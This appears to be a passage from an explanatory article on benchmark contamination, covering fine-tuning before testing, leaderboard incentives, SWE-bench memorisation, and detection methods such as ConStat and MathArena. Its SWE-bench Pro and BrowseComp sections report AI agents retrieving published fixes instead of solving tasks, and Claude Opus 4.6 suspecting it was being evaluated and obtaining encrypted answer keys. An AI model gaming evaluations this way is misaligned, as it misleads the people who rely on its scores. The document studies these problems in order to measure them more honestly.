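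Rankings can agree without being right. The largest model in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. If fine-tuning removes most other differences, every benchmark will mainly rank the models by size, and the rankings will agree. That would be useful for choosing between models of very different sizes, but most people want to compare close rivals. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning had gone wrong, which in some cases meant that many models had not improved. Rankings on those benchmarks might have agreed less.

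A public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, now uses the same approach, fine-tuning every model on the same training set before testing it. It is meant for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

### Practice without a training set

AIME and many other popular benchmarks have no official training set. Testers can train models on problems from other sources, but the choice of source affects the scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

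Their alternative is *test-time alignment*, which uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model practises repeatedly on a single question with a known answer to learn the expected format. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times without seeing the correct answer. The program treats the most common answer as correct, and training makes responses with that answer more likely. If 20 of the 32 attempts at the stamp problem gave 31, those 20 would earn the reward. If most attempts gave the wrong answer, 45, the model would learn to give it more consistently.

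Without the first stage, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 per cent of its responses on a test of clinical diagnosis, because giving the same answer every time always wins a majority vote.

The second stage exposes the model to the test questions, so Wang and Heckel checked whether the gains were limited to those questions. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models scored nearly the same on both, so the training had improved performance on problems of that kind in general.

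They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After test-time alignment of all the models, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. A Llama model showed a similar pattern. The base model's score on MATH500 rose from a published 0.6 per cent to 40.5 per cent after alignment, while a fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0 to 46.3 per cent.

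The fall in the fine-tuned model's score is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from other papers and measured the "after" scores themselves, so some of the change may come from differences in prompts, answer length and scoring. Those differences probably don't explain most of the gap's narrowing from 49 points to under 6.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead. DeepSeek made them by *distillation*, training smaller models on the output of a stronger one. Wang and Heckel suggest that the smaller models learned better reasoning from the stronger one, and that many of the other fine-tuning methods mostly made models familiar with the task.

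This may be too harsh on the other methods. Test-time alignment is itself hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced some of the fine-tuned models. If both kinds of training make a model solve more problems, the experiment shows that the gain is easy to reproduce with very few labelled examples, but not that the original gain was only familiarity with the format. A model that goes from 20 correct answers in 32 attempts to 32 has become more reliable, which users would notice. The result is much stronger evidence against the claim that a particular fine-tuning method adds 27 points of reasoning ability that the base model could not easily have acquired.

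### Leaderboards as contests

Developers have good reason to practise for a test if their rivals do. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. The organiser of a leaderboard first announces how the test will work. Each developer then decides how much extra training, $e$, to do for that test. If the developer's model finishes in place $k$, the developer's payoff is

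$$U=R_k-c(e),$$

where $R_k$ is the value of that place, in publicity or customers for example, and $c(e)$ is the cost of the extra training. The researchers ask whether the game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no developer would want to change while the others stay the same.

Suppose first place is worth 60 units more than second, and the developer in second place can overtake the leader by spending 5 on training. If it does, the former leader trains a little more and retakes first place, so the 5 units are wasted. The rival can then spend more, or stop and save the money. If it stops, the leader no longer needs the extra training and stops too, which lets the rival overtake cheaply again, so no outcome is stable.

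Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is the one in which nobody does any extra training, and in which the models finish in order of their real capability. It exists only if

$$c(e_k)\ge R_{k-1}-R_k$$

for every place $k$ below the first, where $e_k$ is the extra training that the model in place $k$ needs to overtake the one above it. In other words, overtaking must cost at least as much as it brings in. This is least likely when models have nearly equal scores, as they do on old benchmarks that most models have mastered and on very hard ones that few can do. The abstract of the paper says that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem applies only when the prize is large enough. It also assumes that each developer settles on a definite amount of training and does not choose at random.

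If the organiser fine-tunes every model before the test, a model needs more extra training to overtake another, because further training brings smaller and smaller gains. One estimate of this effect used five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without fine-tuning by the organiser, 18 extra training steps would have been enough for one model to overtake another. After the organiser had fine-tuned every model for 3,000 steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

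The second number comes from extending fitted curves to more than a hundred times the 3,000 steps measured, so its exact size is unreliable. Neighbouring models in this ranking differed at least twofold in size, while rivals on a real leaderboard may be much closer. The proof also assumes that the more capable model always scores higher after the same amount of practice, which is plausible for models of different sizes in one family but less obvious for models with different strengths.

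Developers can also gain an advantage without training for a particular set of questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people choose between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test several private versions there and publish only the best result, and that one company tested 27 before releasing a model that took second place. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would, on average, be about two standard errors too high by chance. Fine-tuning every model before the vote would not correct for this selection. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines how leaderboards based on people's preferences affect the variety of models that companies build.

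### Limits of equal preparation

Most people use a model as its developer released it, so they benefit from any practice that improved it, and a test that cancels out that practice could lead them to choose the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend ordinary testing for deciding whether a model is ready to use and train-before-test for choosing a model to adapt. But hardly anyone asks a chatbot questions with options labelled A to D, so the newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU probably overstated the difference that users would notice. Practice in solving word problems is more likely to be useful.

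Equal preparation also doesn't suit tests of how models handle something new. Training every model on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, for example, would defeat the purpose of the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a score after fine-tuning mixes a model's ability to generalise with its ability to learn from the extra examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. The proposal likewise depends on giving every model the same preparation. If one company owns the best data for this, a tester cannot use it to prepare rival models, and the researchers concede that this would be hard to correct for. Test-time alignment does not need such data, but it relies on finding the most common of many answers. This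 works when the answers are numbers or letters but not when they are computer programs, since two correct programs may look completely different.

The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. The study of 56 models took about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for the tests. In a trial by Wang and Heckel with a small model on GSM8K, evaluation took 32 times as much computation with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.6 times as much with test-time alignment. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could save money by running fewer benchmarks, because the rankings agree more closely after fine-tuning.

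Closed models are a more serious difficulty because outsiders can't download them, and some companies make it hard to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues say the companies are at fault, and that tests of this kind would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose between two commercial models now.

The evidence comes almost entirely from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest had 70 billion parameters in the first study, 14 billion in the study of 24 benchmarks and 7 billion in the comparison of Qwen mathematics models. The leading developers may all have trained their models so much on standard question formats that more training would make little difference, just as fine-tuning did little for the newer models in the first study. In that case, comparisons between their models on MMLU or GSM8K would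 be less distorted than those between the models of 2023. Unequal training could still affect results on newer kinds of tests that require many steps and the use of tools. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended their method to such tasks.

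## Software and web-search tests, where the three senses do not sort cleanly

A contest problem is self-contained, consisting of a few sentences and an answer. In programming and web-search tests, the answers also appear in real programs and web pages, which a model may have learned for reasons unrelated to the test. Many of these tests also let the model run commands or go online, so it can come across an answer during the test.

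### What a model may know about a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is based on a bug report or request, called an issue, that programmers have since resolved in one of 12 public Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue without seeing the tests that grade the change. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

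A model's training data could contain several kinds of text related to one Django task:

| Training text | What it reveals | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own files | The issue, the fix and the tests | Exact overlap |
| The GitHub discussion of the fix | The issue and the fix | Exact overlap |
| A later copy of Django | The fix without the issue | Partial copy of the item |
| Release notes for a later version | What changed, sometimes with new names | None |
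| An earlier copy of Django | How the code is organised | None |

Developers train most models on public code, so a typical model's training data probably includes Django's code from both before and after the fix. The earlier code contains neither the question nor the answer, but knowing it would save a programmer hours of reading.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had trained on some of the tasks, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

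To look for memorised tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details that its questions had not supplied. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed the details itself. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

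All three models recalled something. Given part of an issue's description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the fix had added to Django. Given only the task ID for another issue, Gemini produced details of the issue and its fix. Django's code alone would not link the fix to that ID, so Gemini had presumably seen the benchmark or the GitHub page for the fix.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than it appears that the model had seen the fix. OpenAI says Claude recalled a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, including a comment that it quoted word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting the lines Claude quoted, and GPT-5's prompt had already included what the change was meant to stop. Claude could have learned those lines from any copy of Astropy that predates the fix.

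The audit gives examples of remembered tasks but doesn't count them, so it can't show how much memory raised any score. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests required details the issue never mentioned, such as a function called `get_annotation`, and others checked for features the issue didn't describe. The flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

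These flaws make memorization more useful, because a model trained on the fix can supply the unstated name, while a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced it. That information could have come from release notes. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, but if all of them depended on such information, it added 6.2 points to the score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

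OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training. The examples alone don't establish this, but the benchmark's flawed tests were reason enough to stop using it.

A model may not need to have memorized a solution if the issue description contains it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 251 patches, or code changes, that a GPT-4 system wrote for the original SWE-bench. For about a third of them, the issue description included the complete solution.

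### Knowing the codebase

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named the right file for 76 per cent of issues in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch, no model did better than 53 per cent.

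The gap suggests that models know the benchmark's projects unusually well, but the reason could also be that the right file is easier to guess in them. Easier guessing is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. On SWE-bench tasks, up to 35 per cent of the five-token runs in a model's code matched the real code, compared with at most 18 per cent on other benchmarks.

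Neither experiment measures the effect on scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

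| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | 42.3 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may explain its larger drop.

Rewording the issue made little or no difference, while changing the names lowered every score. The disguise could have lowered scores simply by making the tasks harder, since good names help any programmer and `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3 per cent of them with or without the disguise.

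That result is weak evidence, because a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only about 4 points, and the standard error of a score on 110 tasks is nearly as large. The number of actions GPT-5.4-mini took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 per cent on the new tasks, apparently because the model had relied on familiar names to find its way around the older projects.

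Those names could have helped it recall particular fixes or just the layout of the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues also looked for recall directly, by revealing each issue in small pieces and having experts judge what the model added. Every model they tested added details of the fix or the tests on more than 18 per cent of the tasks.

If a model's score depends on knowing the 12 projects in the test, the score is still evidence that the model can solve new issues in those projects, but it is poor evidence of how the model would do on a company's private code.

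### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. OpenAI's probe had found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and an audit suggested about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

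Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in footnotes to their launch announcements but continued to report their scores.

Models looking up answers during the test turned out to be a larger problem. The tasks come from public projects, so the fixes are online, and some copies of the benchmark also included the projects' later history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks. In 63 per cent of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. When Jain restricted web access and removed the later history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell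 from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, Jain found a difference of less than a point, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a fall from 57.5 to 50.6 per cent when only the later history was removed. Jain notes that the wording of the instructions changes how often models look for the fix.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it *solution contamination* when a model solves a task with information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug couldn't copy the fix from a later version of the code. In late 2025 CAISI distinguished this from contaminated training data, because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. It seemed rare at that time. In CAISI's logs for 498 SWE-bench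 Verified tasks, o3 was the only model that had used a newer version of the code in a successful solution, and it did so twice.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. When they changed an instruction to correct a confirmed fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve the revised one from the new text. They also blocked web access during the test. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1 per cent, so faults in the benchmark probably caused most of the strongest models' earlier failures. But the code fixes for the tasks are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues say that blocking the web does not prevent models from using fixes memorised in training.

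### CursorBench and Grok 4.5

CursorBench takes its tasks from Cursor's internal codebases. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record real requests they have made to AI models, and the code changes they later submitted serve as the answers. Because the code isn't public, a model can't find the fixes online, and other model developers should not have them in their training data.

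In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear, left the score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. But its product page for Grok 4.5 included CursorBench among the results.

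The footnote doesn't give the snapshot's date, which determines whether this was exact overlap. Suppose an engineer asked for a change in March. A January snapshot would contain only the code the engineer started from, which is background knowledge. A May snapshot would contain the finished change, though probably not the request. Cursor refreshes the test every two or three months, so a single snapshot could contain the answers to some tasks and only background for others. The word "earlier" suggests background knowledge for the newest tasks, but it doesn't show which kind of overlap applies to the older ones.

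The footnote also omits a possible third kind of exposure. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it records of developers working with AI agents. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the CursorBench tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor, so training on other sessions is close to same-distribution training, even if the training data included none of the requests used in the benchmark. Cursor presents this data as a strength of the model, which is consistent with how most AI developers view training on similar problems.

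Comparisons between different developers' models are affected most. Every leading model has probably been trained on Django's code, but rival developers had no access to Cursor's private code. Keeping a test private protects against leaks into other developers' training data but not into the owner's, and a leak there helps only the owner's models. Outsiders also can't search the test for overlap or run it themselves, which is Ganhotra's objection to internal benchmarks in general.

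handyai's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that Grok 4.5 trailed on two other coding tests, scoring 53 per cent on DeepSWE against 70 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and finishing four and a half points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Given those results, a clear lead on CursorBench would have looked suspicious, although the SWE-bench Pro gap may itself reflect how often each model looked up the fixes.

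The claim about Grok 4.5's ability would be in doubt even if the snapshot contained no answers, because most of Cursor's customers work on their own code, which the model has never seen. Cursor has since moved to a newer version of the test and reports that the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6 per cent on it.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The task is to find the answers online, so looking them up is not in itself cheating. Contamination becomes possible when a page contains an answer because of the benchmark, for example when a research paper prints a question with its solution.

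*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this exposure. In the first, the search results show only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. In the second, a page gives context that narrows the search. In the third, a page contains both the question and the answer, which is the only case that removes the need to search.

Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) that when several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together on BrowseComp, 11 of the 1,266 answers came from benchmark material. Nine were ordinary leaks from public sources such as papers and blog posts. In the other two, the model came to suspect that it was taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the protected answers. Those two cases matter for the security of future tests but had almost no effect on the score.

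According to a summary of the post *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, unintended solutions occurred in 0.87 per cent of problems when several copies of the model worked on them and 0.24 per cent when only one did. Several copies search more, so they have more chances to come across leaked material.

After blocking the sources, Anthropic ran the 11 problems again, and the model still solved eight. This lowered its score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. A similar correction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent. These corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic's checks detected, and an improved check had already found some that the first one missed.

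Training can also provide the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions without any search tool, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was correct. The other five models answered between about 20 and 26 per cent. The models need not have seen the questions to do this, because a model trained on a lot of text about films or football may identify an obscure person from the clues. When it has a search tool, it may then use the web only to confirm the guess.

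The researchers also let models search a fixed collection of documents after removing every page that supported the right answer. The average score fell to 6.2 per cent, from 26.1 per cent without any search. This suggests that the models were poor at working from evidence, but the collection also contained misleading documents, which could have led the models to abandon correct guesses.

On 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, no model got even 2 per cent right without searching. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both tests. So general knowledge can make a BrowseComp score overstate how well a model finds things it doesn't already know, even without contamination in any of the three senses.

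### Exposure during training and exposure during the test

For SWE-bench and BrowseComp, readers therefore need to know both whether the training set was clean and what the model could find while it worked (its *exposure during the test*). This exposure is less of a concern for CursorBench, whose fixes aren't public, unless the test environment contains them.

Exposure during the test is easier to measure than exposure during training, because a tester can block a web page and repeat the question without retraining the model. The inflation formula, $I=s(a_1-a_0)$, still applies, where $s$ is the share of tasks on which the model found the answer, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are its accuracy on those tasks with the source available and blocked, respectively.

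| Test and model | Correct answers taken from a leaked source | Still correct with the source blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, an unnamed leading model (Dan and colleagues) | 351 | 237 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 | 8 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 | 5 |

Models can often solve the tasks whose answers they copy. In the first row, $s$ is 48 per cent, $a_1$ is 100 per cent and $a_0$ is 68 per cent, so copying added about 16 points. In Jain's figures for Opus 4.8, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the score, but the score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed off the sources, so the model could probably solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

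These calculations may overstate the inflation. An agent's results vary between attempts, so rerunning only the tasks it has already solved can lower the number of successes but not raise it. Cutting off web access can also remove documentation that a programmer would normally use.

A model that copied a fix did produce code that passed the tests, but only with access to the published answer, so the item claim needs that qualification too. The new-problem claim has even weaker support, because a new bug has no published fix to copy. A newer test protects against training exposure only until its answers appear online. After that, a model with web access can find them, however old its training data is.

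Access to the answers can also change comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the same kind of test to several programming languages, Jain found that Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with the usual access and by 6.0 points under the stricter rules, with both models at maximum effort. More than half of the newer model's apparent lead therefore came from access to the answers.

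## Which comparison tests tell the three senses apart

A tester can learn more about how a model got its score by running several comparison tests instead of one. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a large mathematics benchmark. The tester then gives it the same questions reworded, new questions from the same source, and a different benchmark of the same ability. For the contest with the stamp problem, these would be a paraphrased copy of the 2026 paper, the 2027 paper, and a paper from another contest.

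The table shows invented scores for four models, on the assumption that all the tests are equally hard for a model not prepared for any of them.

| Model | Original test | Reworded questions | New questions, same source | Different benchmark | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 71 | 70 | Exact overlap |
| B | 90 | 89 | 72 | 70 | Variant exposure |
| C | 90 | 89 | 88 | 70 | Same-distribution training |
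| D | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | Broad ability |

Model A's score falls when the questions are merely reworded, so the model seems to have memorised their text. Model B does well on reworded questions but not on new ones, which suggests that it has learned the original problems in some form. Model C does well on any questions from the same source but drops to 70 on questions from other sources, as a model might after heavy training on earlier problems from that source. Model D's score hardly changes.

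If $S_o$, $S_r$, $S_n$ and $S_b$ are the four scores in the order of the columns, the gap between the first and the last splits into three steps:

$$S_o-S_b=(S_o-S_r)+(S_r-S_n)+(S_n-S_b).$$

Most real models have had more than one kind of exposure. Such a model might score 90 on the original questions, 86 on reworded versions, 80 on new questions from the same source, and 70 on new questions from a different source. Of the 20-point drop, 4 points come from changing the wording, 6 from replacing the questions, and 10 from changing the source.

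Small tests make these steps hard to distinguish from chance. Model A's drop from 90 to 72 is more than ten standard errors if each test has 1,000 questions, but less than two if each has 30.

### Why real profiles are less clean

The scores show how widely a gain spreads, but this does not always reveal what was in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on exact copies of half of the MuSR mysteries, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half and stayed flat on the control benchmark. This matches model C's profile, even though Olmo was trained on exact test questions. Training on their rewritten MBPP exercises also raised the score on a different benchmark, which is closer to model D's profile. A model that has memorised the stamp problem may recognise it when reworded and still answer 31, so exact overlap can also look like model B.

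Strong models will look like model D even if they have seen the whole test, because memory cannot add much to their scores.

The last column is the hardest to interpret, because two benchmarks of "mathematical reasoning" can differ in difficulty, answer format and topic. A fall from 88 to 70 might be unrelated to training on earlier problems of the same kind. The studies of altered questions also cast doubt on the assumption of equal difficulty in the other columns.

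### ConStat

*ConStat* makes the same three comparisons without assuming that the two tests in each comparison are equally hard. It estimates their relative difficulty from the scores of other models, called reference models, on both tests.

Let $D$ be the original benchmark and $D_{ref}$ the comparison test. $F_D(x)$ is the share of reference models that score $x$ or less on $D$, and $F_{ref}(x)$ is the same share for $D_{ref}$. A suspect model $M$ takes the comparison test, and its score $S_{ref}(M)$ gives it a rank among the reference models. The method then looks up the score that goes with this rank on the original benchmark and subtracts it from the suspect's actual score there:

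$$\delta = S_D(M)-F_D^{-1}\big(F_{ref}(S_{ref}(M))\big).$$

In the researchers' illustration, a suspect model scores 60 per cent on the comparison test and 72 per cent on the original benchmark. For the reference models, 60 per cent on the comparison test corresponds to 37 per cent on the original benchmark, which must be much harder. The estimated inflation is therefore 72 minus 37, or 35 points, whereas subtracting the suspect model's comparison score from its benchmark score would have given 12.

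The researchers used 20 reference models and an imaginary one that guesses at random. With so few models, there are gaps between the ranks, so they drew a smooth curve through the points. They also repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the questions and the reference models to see how much inflation could arise by chance.

For the first two comparison tests, GPT-4 Turbo reworded questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and wrote about 1,000 new questions in the style of each benchmark. The third test used existing benchmarks, such as MathQA for GSM8K, but none was chosen for MMLU.

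#### Models with known exposure

The researchers tested ConStat by fine-tuning small models on half of a benchmark and using the other half to measure how much this had inflated their scores. With new questions as the comparison, ConStat detected 60 of 61 contaminated models. The best rival method detected 71 per cent, even with a threshold tuned on questions that the models had definitely not seen. These results cover only contaminated models, and ConStat's 5 per cent significance threshold should also flag about one clean model in twenty.

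Real profiles can fall between those of models A and B, as the models fine-tuned on GSM8K show. Among those that ConStat detected using reworded questions, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured with new questions. More than half of the advantage from training on exact copies therefore remained when the questions were reworded. At this ratio, a model whose score of 90 included 18 points of inflation would score about 82 on reworded questions and 72 on new ones.

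Testing with reworded questions failed to detect models that had trained on paraphrases or had made only one pass through the data. The researchers consider these cases more likely in practice. If they are right, most exact overlap will probably look like variant exposure to a tester.

#### Models with unknown exposure

The researchers then tested each reference model against the others. None did significantly worse on reworded questions, but several did in the other comparisons. The table shows some of these results.

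| Model | Benchmark | Comparison test | Estimated inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | New questions | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | New questions | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | HellaSwag | New questions | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | MathQA | 16.3 |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | MathQA | 36.4 |

The largest number is probably the least informative, because the two benchmarks were run in different formats. On GSM8K a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers ran MathQA so that the model had to choose an option immediately. They suspect that this hurt the Phi models in particular, which are small and trained to reason step by step. Phi-2 has model C's profile, but much of the gap may be due to the difference in format.

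Three models that led the 7-billion-parameter class on a public leaderboard in May 2024 also scored about 9 points higher on GSM8K than on new questions. The researchers suggest that selection could be the cause. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and many developers made new models by merging existing ones and keeping the settings with the best benchmark scores. Such selection can inflate a score even if no test question enters the training text.

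ConStat's main limitation is that it measures inflation relative to the reference models. If most of them had trained on GSM8K's training problems, a new model that had done the same would show no inflation. ConStat can therefore detect same-distribution training when it is unusual, but not when every developer does it, which is usually the case. Fine-tuning every model equally before the test works better in that case. GPT-4 Turbo's imitations also only approximate new questions from the same source, and they are probably easier for GPT-4 Turbo itself.

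### New questions

Researchers can write new questions that match the originals more closely. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, over a thousand new grade-school math problems, by following the procedure behind GSM8K as closely as possible. Some models scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The ConStat paper points out that GSM1k came without a statistical test, and that slight differences between the two sets might explain part of the gap. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because leading models solve nearly all problems of this kind, which leaves little room for a gap.

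Contests supply new questions every year at no cost to the tester. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics contest problems as soon as the organisers release them, and marks any model that came out after the contest as possibly contaminated. By spring 2025 it had covered 30 models and 149 problems from five contests, with four attempts at each problem.

#### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

MathArena compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for about a year, with their scores on the new AIME 2025. It used human contestants' scores to correct for the difference in difficulty. For example, if a model's 2025 score would have put a person in the top tenth, its expected 2024 score was the one that put a person in the top tenth in 2024. ConStat does the same calculation with reference models instead of people. People suit this purpose well because they took each exam when it was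 new.

Most models beat their expected 2024 score by 10 to 20 per cent. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, beat it by nearly 60 per cent. The differences between the two years were much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less famous contest.

The researchers call this strong evidence that AIME 2024 had contaminated most leading models. The evidence would be stronger with more problems, because every model faced the same 30 each year. If the 2024 problems happened to suit models better than people, all the models would have beaten expectations together. The HMMT results provide some reassurance that models had not simply become worse at new contests. The comparison can't identify the kind of exposure, because copies of the 2024 problems, reworded versions, and settings that a developer had chosen by testing on AIME 2024 would all raise the 2024 score.

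New problems can also resemble older ones. The researchers searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 from HMMT 2025. They think these had little effect on the results because most were easy. Even so, testing a model on the day of a contest rules out exact overlap but not variant exposure.

#### Results on later contests

The next table gives some MathArena scores for 2025, in per cent. SMT is a tournament at Stanford. AIME is a qualifier for USAMO, the national olympiad, which requires full proofs. Expert graders marked the models' USAMO attempts. In the first three columns, o3 and o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort.

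| | AIME | HMMT | SMT | USAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 24 |
| o3 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 91.7 | 82.5 | 88.7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 67.0 | 5 |
| Top 1 per cent of human contestants | 84.4 | 66.8 | 77.0 | – |

The SMT column is the best evidence for the claim about new problems, because the organisers published those problems after the models' release. AIME and HMMT took place in February 2025, before the release of every model in the table except DeepSeek-R1, so the other models could have seen those problems. The three strongest models outscored the top 1 per cent of contestants on SMT, whose problems they could not have memorised. The models therefore had real ability, although contamination had inflated their AIME 2024 scores.

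The last column looks like model C's fall on a different benchmark. The best model earned 24 per cent of the marks, while the median human earned 36 per cent. Part of the gap arises because USAMO's problems are harder and its contestants had all done well on AIME. But developers had also trained these models mainly on problems with short answers that a program can check, so the models had less practice at writing proofs. By the middle of 2025, however, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

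Testing a model on new questions doesn't rule out same-distribution training. A developer can train a model on every AIME since the contest began in 1983, along with thousands of imitations, and next year's paper will still be new. Only a different benchmark can show whether a high score on that paper indicates wider mathematical ability. MathArena's almost identical rankings of models on AIME, HMMT and SMT, with correlations above 0.97, don't show this, because a developer who prepares a model for one of these contests prepares it for all of them.

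#### LiveCodeBench and LiveAoPSBench

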